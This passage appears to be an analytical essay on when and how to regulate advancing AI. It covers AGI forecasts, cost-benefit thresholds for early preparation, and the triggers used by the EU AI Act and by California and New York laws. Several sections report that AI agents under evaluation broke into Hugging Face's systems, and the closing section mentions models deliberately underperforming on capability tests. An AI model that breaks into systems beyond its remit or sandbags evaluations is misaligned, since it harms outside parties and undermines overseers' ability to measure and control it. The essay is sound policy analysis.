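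Computers can now intervene in at least some settings. Software agents run experiments, and the games in ARC-AGI-3 require a player to discover what objects do by acting on them. Fjelland tested conversation using Mitsuku, an older chatbot that called a question about shaking hands dumb and could not explain why. This is little evidence about current models. His conclusion is also conditional, since he says that computers will never acquire human-like intelligence as long as they do not grow up, belong to a culture and act in the world. This does not rule out a robot that does all three, so it does not establish his stronger claim that general AI is impossible in principle.

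His most persuasive example comes from the writer Theodore Roszak. A skilled psychiatrist treats patients who have nightmares and believe that people are watching them and will hurt them. They all get worse despite his efforts. His office is in the Buchenwald concentration camp. A human doctor who read only the case notes would misunderstand these patients as badly as a language model would, so the example does not prove that understanding needs a body. But anyone in the building would know where it was, and the people writing the notes might never think to mention it. A model has to get such facts from its training, its input or its own observations. Cameras and fuller records could supply more of them, though the model would still have to recognise which ones matter.

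## Does distance from general AI justify regulating only present systems?

Nobody has shown that general AI is impossible, but many people expect it to take decades. Officials have treated that delay as a reason to write rules only for systems they can already examine. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy for the US president, set out the reasoning most clearly in October 2016:

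1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. Narrow solutions do not generalise, so progress in narrow AI brings general AI little closer.
3. The right policies for the near to medium term are "almost exactly the same" whether or not fears of superintelligent general AI are justified.
4. Therefore those fears "should have little impact on current policy".

The council still wanted the government to monitor progress towards general AI at home and abroad, asked industry to warn officials when important milestones were close, and supported research on longer-term capabilities. For that reason, *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, called the result "very promising". By contrast, Bundy (2017), in *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*, praised the council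 because he thought it had wisely ignored such dangers, since the immediate actions should be the same either way.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. If the right policies are the same, it hardly matters whether general AI is five or fifty years away, but if they differ, the conclusion depends on when general AI arrives, which nobody knows.

### When forecasters expect general AI

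The council's own evidence did not justify as much confidence as its covering letter expressed in calling human-level general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years, or before late 2036. One of the council's footnotes gave expert estimates ranging from 2030 to centuries away. Another cited a review which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss.

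Newer forecasts also vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) in spring 2026. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the website Metaculus combines its users' predictions.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes several tests, including conversation and an old video game | August 2028 |
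| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
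| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |

The conditions attached to these forecasts matter as much as the dates. AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* sets a demanding standard for AGI, defining it as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100. If they do, the median date is 2050. Together, these figures imply a chance of about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), though medians from two questions do not combine exactly. The panel could also take some years to agree after such a system appears.

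A lot of the spread in forecasts comes from definitions. On Metaculus, where the same kind of people answer both questions, the harder tests add four years. In the AI Impacts survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks added 69 years. Since occupations consist of tasks, automating occupations can hardly be much harder than automating tasks, so most of that gap must come from how people reacted to the wording. The 69-year gap is far larger than the 18 years between Metaculus's 2032 and the expert panel's 2050.

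Forecasts of general AI also depend on who makes them. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* warns that the forecasting site Metaculus seems to attract people unusually interested in AI. It also considers the site's definition of general AI too strict, because it requires robotics, and too loose, because a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a median chance of only 25% that AI would meet this definition by 2048.

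Some forecasts from that time have already failed. In 2025, AI achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Less than a year later, OpenAI announced its proposed solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

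But AI has advanced fastest in mathematics, so these misses are weaker evidence about when it will do every office job. Forecasts of general AI have usually been too optimistic. The council cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put general AI about 20 years away. Forecasters have also been too pessimistic about particular achievements, so their record is a reason to widen the range of dates rather than move it earlier or later.

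"At least decades" is therefore still a reasonable central estimate under a demanding definition, but treating an earlier arrival as very unlikely is no longer reasonable. Metaculus's median for its harder definition falls four years before the end of the period that the council thought safe. A government cannot settle the matter by asking more experts, because Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

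### Did narrow methods generalise?

The second premise rests on a footnote describing narrow AI as a toolkit. Each application seemed to need its own methods, so nobody could extend one solution into general intelligence. This described AI well in 2016, the year of AlphaGo's victory. In a sense it is still correct, because nobody built today's general-purpose models by extending a Go program or a fraud detector. Those models are broad because of their training data. The council may have been right about narrow solutions but wrong to infer that broad systems were far off.

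The council had asked researchers what milestones would show that general AI might be approaching. Some suggested success at broader, less structured tasks, such as a robot that could do all routine housecleaning as well as a person, which nobody has built. Others suggested a single method for work that had previously needed several, and language models now translate, classify pictures, write programs and produce formal plans. The technical challenge researchers named most often was transfer learning. The council imagined a model that, having learned to translate English into Spanish, could learn much more quickly to translate Chinese into French or write Russian poetry. General-purpose models can do all three without separate training for each.

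Progress on two of these three milestones doesn't show that general AI is close, because AI systems still lack lasting learning and the ability to work in unfamiliar homes. But the council had recommended updating the milestones as the evidence changed and reporting on them to senior officials. A government that followed this advice would have had to reconsider the second premise.

### Would the same policies do either way?

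In 2016 the third premise was fairly plausible. The council argued that the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with present problems of security, privacy and safety, while paying for research on later ones. A government that learns to investigate crashes of driverless cars gains staff and methods that it could use for more capable systems. But some policies look much better or worse depending on what the government expects.

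| Policy | If AI stays close to its present abilities | If much more capable AI may come soon |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of training and testing | Less urgent, because most harm comes from products in use | Important, because a system could do harm before its release |
| Oversight of a developer's internal use | Ordinary workplace and data law may be enough | Important, because a company could use its best model for months before selling it |
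| Free release of model weights | Helps competition, research and defence | Could spread a dangerous capability that nobody can recall |
| Limits on who may build leading models | Concentrates power in a few companies | Could keep dangerous models under supervision |
| Incident reports, whistleblower protection, expert officials | Useful | Useful |

The first row has already changed, because in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A regulator in 2016 would have seen oversight of testing as speculative, but ten years later it addressed a type of incident that had already happened. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that US state laws may be poorly suited to such events, and that gaps in European reporting duties could also leave similar incidents unreported.

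Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, both critics of alarm about superintelligence, also provide evidence against the third premise. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides policies into those that help whatever happens and those that help only if they are right about AI. Transparency rules, early-warning systems and whistleblower protection belong to the first group. Encouraging open models and competition between regulators belongs to the second, because these could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Limiting the number of companies with powerful AI might have the opposite effects. They conclude that compromise will not remove this tension, but hope people on both sides can agree on the first group.

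### The case for restraint

The legal scholar Chris Reed thought it too early for a general system of AI regulation. In *How should we regulate artificial intelligence?* (2018), he proposed working step by step within laws that already make people and companies liable for harm. If an AI system wrongly refuses a loan, a court can ask how it reached the decision and order the lender to pay compensation. The court usually needs an explanation only after the event. Reed would require one in advance where AI threatens fundamental rights or the public needs reassurance, and would add new rules where existing law clearly fails. He called the general approach "masterly inactivity" and preferred it to "a rush to regulate in ignorance".

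Some writers wanted to leave even more to the market. Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, argued that innovation should continue unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm, and that society can deal with any problems later. *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, takes a narrower objection from a Stanford study panel, that AI has no clear definition and its risks differ too much between uses for one set of rules.

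Narayanan and Kapoor offer a fuller defence of restraint. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control without drastic government intervention. They expect its effects to be large but slow. In their May 2026 update, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they explain that companies must turn a new capability into products and reorganise their work before it changes the economy. Narayanan, in slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, expects the transformation to take decades. On this view, even general AI would not transform society overnight, and governments would have time to respond.

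Rules for systems that are never built can also do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the US government once feared criminals would use encryption to hide their messages. It restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself a way into private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations reversed most of these measures, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had lasted, people might never have known what they had prevented.

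They also object to restrictions on principle, arguing that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A licence requirement for training large models needs a stronger justification than a grant for better computer security, even if a forecaster thinks both would reduce risk equally.

Preparing for distant systems also takes attention from present harms. A legislature can pass only so many laws, and an agency that assigns some of its ten AI specialists to hypothetical superintelligence has fewer to work on biased hiring software. Narayanan and Kapoor list discrimination, worsening labour conditions, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press among the risks that matter more if AI is a normal technology. Holding off on regulating future systems does not justify neglecting these risks. Jotwell,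 a site where legal scholars review each other's work, notes that their argument does not extend to laws against the harms of existing AI.

### The case for acting early

Thierer and colleagues assume that governments can deal with problems later. David Collingridge explained in 1980 why that may be difficult. When a technology is new, governments can control it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, control has become slow and expensive. Chesterman (2023) illustrates this dilemma with cars in *From Ethics to Law*. In 1906 a British Royal Commission thought the main risk of cars was the dust they raised. Transport now produces about a quarter of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, and whole cities depend on cars.

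The example is awkward for both sides, because a strict law against dust would not have helped the climate. Collingridge put less hope in prediction than in keeping decisions flexible or reversible. That suggests building the ability to change course rather than trying to guess every harm and write a rule for it.

Legislation is slow even when everyone can see the problem. *AI as a challenge for legal regulation* notes that democracies need time for debate and compromise, while technology keeps changing. *Legal framework for the coexistence of humans and conscious AI* says ChatGPT and GPT-4 made years of work on the European Union's AI Act at least partly obsolete and forced a hurried redraft. Supporters of early regulation could conclude that Europe should have prepared for general-purpose models sooner. Reed's supporters could reply that the drafters did act early but prepared for the wrong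 systems.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid strict rules for now but spend heavily on the ability to regulate well later. Recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and designing legal powers take years, so a government that waits until the risks are obvious may act too late for moderate measures to work. Winter and Bullock accept that prediction often fails. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home taping that personal computers soon made largely obsolete. They therefore favour reports to government, independent audits and whistleblower protection, which impose few costs on companies and do not require anyone to predict which danger will come first.

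Compensation after the event also fails when a harm cannot be undone. A lender can repay a customer, but nobody can recall model weights once thousands of people have copied them, and no court can compensate the victims of a deadly pandemic. Kolt (2024) adds that AI companies face strong pressure to outpace competitors and are unlikely to bear the full cost of the harm they cause. The threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent if the damages would exceed everything the company owns.

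Lawyers often invoke the precautionary principle in such cases. It holds that governments may act against a serious danger before scientists are certain of it. Chesterman notes that a weak version is a truism and a strong one is self-defeating, because precautions can also do harm. He thought the principle suited general AI better than driverless cars, whose dangers people already understand. Even so, he judged in 2023 that general AI was too distant to justify stopping research well short of it. He described masterly inactivity as a way to buy time to develop a strategy, not as a strategy in itself.

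### When preparation pays

A small calculation shows how likely a danger must be before preparation is worthwhile. Suppose preparation costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 20. If p is the chance that the country will need it, the expected saving is 20p. Preparation pays when 20p is greater than 1, so p must exceed 5%. If it works only half the time, the expected saving falls to 10p and p must exceed 10%. In general,

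p > cost / (chance that preparation works × loss)

This assumes that a government that doesn't prepare now never will. But in a 2016 interview that MIRI quotes, Barack Obama thought it prudent to look for benchmarks of approaching general intelligence, and expected that later generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out". Suppose a government that waits has an even chance of noticing the danger in time, and would then prepare at the same cost. The expected cost of waiting is then p × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 20), or 10.5p, so preparing immediately is worthwhile only if p exceeds about 9.5%.

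| Chance of noticing the danger in time | Preparation always works | Preparation works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 10% |
| One in two | 9.5% | 18% |

A government's chance of noticing progress toward general AI in time depends on its access to information. The National Science and Technology Council warned in 2016 that monitoring would become harder if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive. Anthropic's redactions to METR's 2026 assessment support this warning. Reporting duties would therefore help even a government that prefers to wait.

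The burden a policy imposes matters just as much. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. If such a rule imposes a burden of 0.1 units and otherwise has the same effect, it is worthwhile when p exceeds 0.5%. A ban on training more capable models might impose a burden of 10 units in lost medicines and other benefits, in which case p would have to exceed 50%. The same estimate of p can therefore justify a reporting rule without justifying a ban.

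Narayanan and Kapoor reject cost-benefit analysis based on estimated probabilities of AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past ones, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. The break-even method partly avoids this problem because it requires only a judgement about whether the probability is high enough to justify a given measure. People with very different forecasts may agree that it is when the measure is cheap.

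The method does not address their other objection, that a policy's effects can be uncertain in direction as well as size. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might prevent misuse, but one stolen model or shared flaw could then do much more damage. If a policy increases the expected loss, no value of p makes it worthwhile.

No one should assume a loss from general AI so large that it would justify any precaution. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money on preparation, because even a 5% chance of a positive effect would justify the cost many times over. That follows only if the effect is large enough, and the same money could instead pay for vaccines or flood defences. Their argument is more convincing as a case for employing a few hundred expert officials than for almost unlimited spending.

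### Dangerous abilities short of general AI

In this calculation, p is the chance that some system will be able to do the harm the government is preparing for, whether or not that system is general AI. The council contrasted superintelligent general AI with "less extreme risks already seen today", which left out everything in between, such as a system that could be very dangerous in one field while lacking many of the abilities of an ordinary office worker.

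Finding software flaws doesn't require the ability to learn a job over several months, follow a film or clean a house, so a program could fail most definitions of AGI and still help someone shut down a hospital's computers. Winter and Bullock cite reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws, many of them critical, that the software's makers hadn't known about. They add that releasing such a model without warning would probably have been legal.

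Slow adoption gives little protection against misuse. A bank may take years to reorganise its work around AI, but an attacker can use a new model on the day it becomes available. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in their update, where they separate the economic effects of AI from the risk of misuse. Their answer to misuse is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years, and that defenders ended up benefiting from these tools because they had better access to their own systems. In biology, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials whether or not an attacker uses AI.

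These defences would be useful almost regardless of when general AI arrives, but someone has to build them before they are needed. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government has done too little, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies are poorly defended. They also argue that restricting a leading model gains at most a few months before freely available models catch up. Hospitals, for example, would benefit little from those months unless they had the staff and money to use them to repair their software.

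## How laws deal with capabilities that may change

Better defences for a hospital help whatever AI model an attacker uses, but a law that puts duties on companies has to be more specific. It needs a trigger, which is a fact that decides who owes the duty and when. AI laws mostly use one of four triggers: what people use a system for, how much computation went into a model, how large its developer is, or what tests show a model can do. Each has different effects if AI improves faster or more slowly than lawmakers expected.

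| Trigger | Example | If capabilities arrive sooner | If they arrive later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Ranking job applicants | Covers better systems in the same use, but misses harm outside the listed uses | Still deals with present harms |
| Model | Training with more than 10^25 operations | Covers large models before anyone knows their uses, but misses capable models that needed less | Developers of harmless models do unnecessary work |
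| Developer | Annual revenue above $500 million | Can cover models a company keeps for itself, but misses a small company with a better method | A few rich companies bear a modest cost |
| Demonstrated capability | Helping a beginner make a biological weapon | Applies once a test finds the ability, which is too late if nobody tests | Costs little apart from the testing |

### Laws about uses

Use-based rules suit categorisation and recommendation because the harm depends largely on what people do with the output. One example is biometric categorisation, which sorts people by data about their bodies, such as images of their faces. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that use such data to deduce someone's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, with exceptions for labelling lawfully collected data and for some police work. Inferring other protected characteristics is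 a "high-risk" use, which is legal but brings duties on data quality, testing, record-keeping and human oversight. A photo filter that detects a face to add a hat falls under neither rule, although all three systems could run on the same neural network.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists other banned practices, including social scoring and recognising emotions at work or in schools. It also lists other high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing and migration. AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts is also high-risk.

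A company could try to escape such rules by having a person approve whatever the software suggests. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that draft guidance from the European Commission, the EU's executive, focuses on the software's actual influence on the decision. A tool that ranks job applicants may therefore count as high-risk even if a manager formally makes the choice.

Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Companies can still automate such decisions when a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents, but they must then usually let the person contest the result and ask for a human to step in. The word "solely" made the rule easier to avoid, but in December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice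 partly closed this gap by ruling that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Article 22 doesn't mention any technique, so it applies to a language model that rejects loan applications just as it applied to older scoring formulas.

The Digital Services Act is the main EU law on recommenders. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations, and Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer a feed that doesn't use profiling. The experiments with chronological feeds suggest that Article 38 protects people's choice more than it changes their attitudes. Articles 34 and 35 are more adaptable. They require very large platforms to assess and reduce the serious risks of their services, including their algorithms, so a platform that replaces matrix factorisation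 with a language model has to assess the new system too.

The Commission has already used this law on a problem that got much less attention when legislators wrote the law. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they stop the spread on their services of apps that make fake nude pictures of real people.

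Use-based rules fail when harm comes from outside the listed uses. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an evaluation, and no list of products would have included them. Politicians can also withdraw such rules. In 2024, Colorado passed a law on AI that makes important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. In May 2026, before the law took effect, the state replaced it with one based mainly on notices. The privacy group EPIC said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

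### How the AI Act came to cover general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems by intended purpose, meaning the use for which the provider designed them. This works for software that only ranks job applicants. A general-purpose model can rank applicants, write programs and answer medical questions, and its provider may not have designed it for any of these in particular. EU governments agreed in December 2022 to extend some duties to general-purpose systems, and the European Parliament proposed its own rules for "foundation models" in June 2023.

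The final Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. Every provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

| Date | Step in the law | AI at the time |
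|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | AI100 still counted every leading application as narrow that September |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the final design | GPT-4 scored 27% on the psychometric definition of AGI |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | OpenAI released its first reasoning model a month later |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for general-purpose models | GPT-5, released that month, scored 57% |
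| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for the listed high-risk uses | Not yet known |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk products | Not yet known |

The Commission therefore could not penalise the provider of a general-purpose model until five years and three months after the proposal. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

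The high-risk duties will take longer still. Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* gives their original dates as 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them by 16 and 12 months, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators fast-tracked the law so that it would take effect before the first original date. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before that date. Companies that sell recruitment software will have had six years and seven months to prepare since the AI Act was proposed.

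If progress continued at the rate Kwa and colleagues measured up to early 2025, leading models would be able to complete tasks about five times as long by the end of the 16-month delay as at its start.

The Commission had already identified recruitment software as high-risk in 2021, so poor foresight did not cause this delay. According to Legal 500, the recitals of the amending law attribute it to the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A government can therefore predict a harm correctly and still lack the standards and staff to deal with it. The duties for general-purpose models became enforceable first, even though negotiators added them late and in a hurry.

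The delay also has a lasting effect, because a high-risk system already on the market before the new date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities face stricter rules. A company that starts selling a recruitment tool in November 2027 could keep selling that version without meeting the high-risk requirements. Replacing the model inside the tool would bring it under those requirements if regulators regard the replacement as a significant design change.

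### What a compute threshold catches

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. For a language model, a common estimate of this number is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros.

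A developer can estimate how much computation training will use before it starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. The main objection is that computation is a poor measure of ability. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three every year. After three years, a developer could do with 10^25 operations what once took 2.7 × 10^26, and an unchanged threshold would no longer cover some models it was meant to cover. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one's answers, or let a model reason for longer when answering, which adds nothing to its training total.

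The threshold can also cover too many models, because developers keep spending more and an ordinary model today may need more computation than the best model of 2023. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But a higher threshold would miss even more of the efficient models, so no single number can correct both errors.

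The Act therefore allows exceptions in both directions. The European Commission's *Article 51* shows that the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that a provider above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The threshold then mainly decides whether the provider must show that a model is safe enough to be exempt or the Commission must show that it is dangerous enough to be covered. This is a sensible use for a crude measure, provided the Commission has enough staff to notice dangerous small models.

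### Updating a law without passing a new one

Legislators often let an executive body change the details of a law later, which lawyers call a delegated power. The European Commission (2025) names two important parts of the AI Act that it can amend this way, the compute threshold and the list of high-risk uses. Parliament and the EU's governments can veto a change, but the change doesn't require a new law.

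The main weakness of delegated powers is that the body holding them may not act, as the threshold shows. In July 2025 the Commission planned to brief governments on an update. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) cites an internal note from around February 2026 that made reviewing the threshold a priority but postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk. By April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and governments had urged one. The threshold in the official text of 27 July 2026 is still 10^25.

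Bertuzzi notes the tension between adapting a rule and keeping it predictable. A company that plans a training run for a year needs to know which duties will apply when it finishes. Changing a threshold also means choosing who is subject to strict rules, and some people will object to leaving that choice to officials.

The Commission can add a high-risk use only in one of the eight areas already in the Act, and only if the new use is at least as risky as those already listed. New areas and new bans need ordinary legislation. Review clauses, which require officials to report on whether a law still works, are meant to prompt such changes. *Article 112* of the Act requires a yearly review of the bans and the high-risk uses. It also requires a review of the eight areas by August 2028 and of the whole Act by August 2029, each repeated every four years. AI can change a lot in four years. For example,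 ChatGPT did not exist four years before the amending law took effect.

Even a yearly review can be out of date when it is published. The first one under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), appeared in May 2026 but examined incidents only up to May 2025. The Commission sorted 3,791 reported incidents and looked at about 30% of them more closely. It relied mainly on a database of media stories, whose summaries were sometimes too short to show whether the Act applied.

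The review did find a gap in the Act, which did not ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or fake intimate images of real people. The amending law added these bans seven weeks later. Legislators had been negotiating that law since the previous November, so the review probably strengthened the case for the bans rather than starting the process.

One EU country had suggested considering a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission thought other laws seemed to cover that risk and continued to monitor the issue. Two months after the review appeared, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The suggested ban would probably not have applied to them, because nobody had intended them to attack a real company.

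### Laws about large developers

American laws on the most advanced models usually set their scope by both the computation used in training and the size of the company. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, a use that a law about products on sale would not cover.

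New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. A Utah bill with the same two numbers failed after the White House told state senators it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Revenue is easy to check, and a company above the limit stays covered when its next model turns out more capable than expected. But revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models are. A new company with sales of $50 million could train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and avoid the heaviest duties. If it found a way to train an equally capable model with only 5 × 10^25 operations, it would have no duties under SB 53. The law requires California's technology department to recommend updated definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

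**Incident reports.** California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York allows 72 hours. These reports are useful however fast AI improves, but they arrive after the harm and contain only what the company noticed and chose to explain. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents, including how many there had been and how they affected the EU.

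Outside auditors can check what a company reports about itself. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and several researchers complained that the EU AI Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify how much computation a provider used and what its safety tests found. California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed that the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. A certified developer would have a defence if someone sued over an injury. Private bodies could update their standards faster than a legislature can. But a developer that chooses its own certifier has a reason to pick a lenient one, and if a certified model caused a harm nobody had foreseen, the victim might get no compensation.

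Congress could change all of this with the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026 and also applies above 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes.

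Whether federal law sets a minimum or a maximum affects how quickly the country can respond to a new capability. If it sets a maximum, only Congress can add duties in the areas the law covers. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objected to a proposal to override state rules for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, answered that companies need a consistent national standard and that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses. A federal minimum would not fully satisfy him, because states could still add different duties.

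### Duties that depend on what a model can do

An if-then duty requires a specified safeguard if a model has a specified ability. For example, if a model can help a beginner make a biological weapon, its developer must block such requests and protect the model from theft before releasing it. In *We, the Robots?* (2021), Chesterman wrote that general AI was worth taking precautions against but was "not a sound basis for regulation today". An if-then duty fits both parts of that view, because it can be in force for years while requiring little more than tests. It also avoids any dispute about whether a system counts as general AI.

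The EU's new bans on generating intimate images and child sexual abuse material come close to this design. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the ability to generate such material does not by itself make a system illegal. A provider breaks the law if it offers a system for that purpose, or if it lacks adequate safeguards and people could foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without major technical changes. The bans therefore cover an image generator as soon as an update makes it capable of this, and the standard for adequate safeguards rises as safeguards improve. Lawmakers still had to name the harm, and they did so only after it had become common.

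AI companies wrote if-then rules for themselves before governments did. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets "High" and "Critical" levels for dangerous abilities, including in biology and cyber-attacks, and describes the safeguards each level requires. But a company can relax its own rules. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might reduce its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The following month, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

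OpenAI's clause has a rational basis. If a dangerous ability is already freely available, a company that holds back prevents less harm and loses customers. But every company can reason this way, so the weakest safeguards in the industry may become the standard for the rest. Only a rule that binds every company would prevent this.

Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its published plan can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but it may change the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California therefore enforces only what the company currently promises. New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it voted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's later changes removed that ban.

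A stricter law could define the dangerous ability itself and let an outside tester decide when a model has it. The tester would need access before release, and before extensive internal use if the danger could arise there. The results would also have to be reliable, but a model may fail to show an ability it has because the tester prompted it badly or because it deliberately underperformed. METR has struggled to write tasks hard enough to measure the newest models, so the condition that triggers an if-then duty is hardest to judge for the systems that lawmakers most want the duty to cover.
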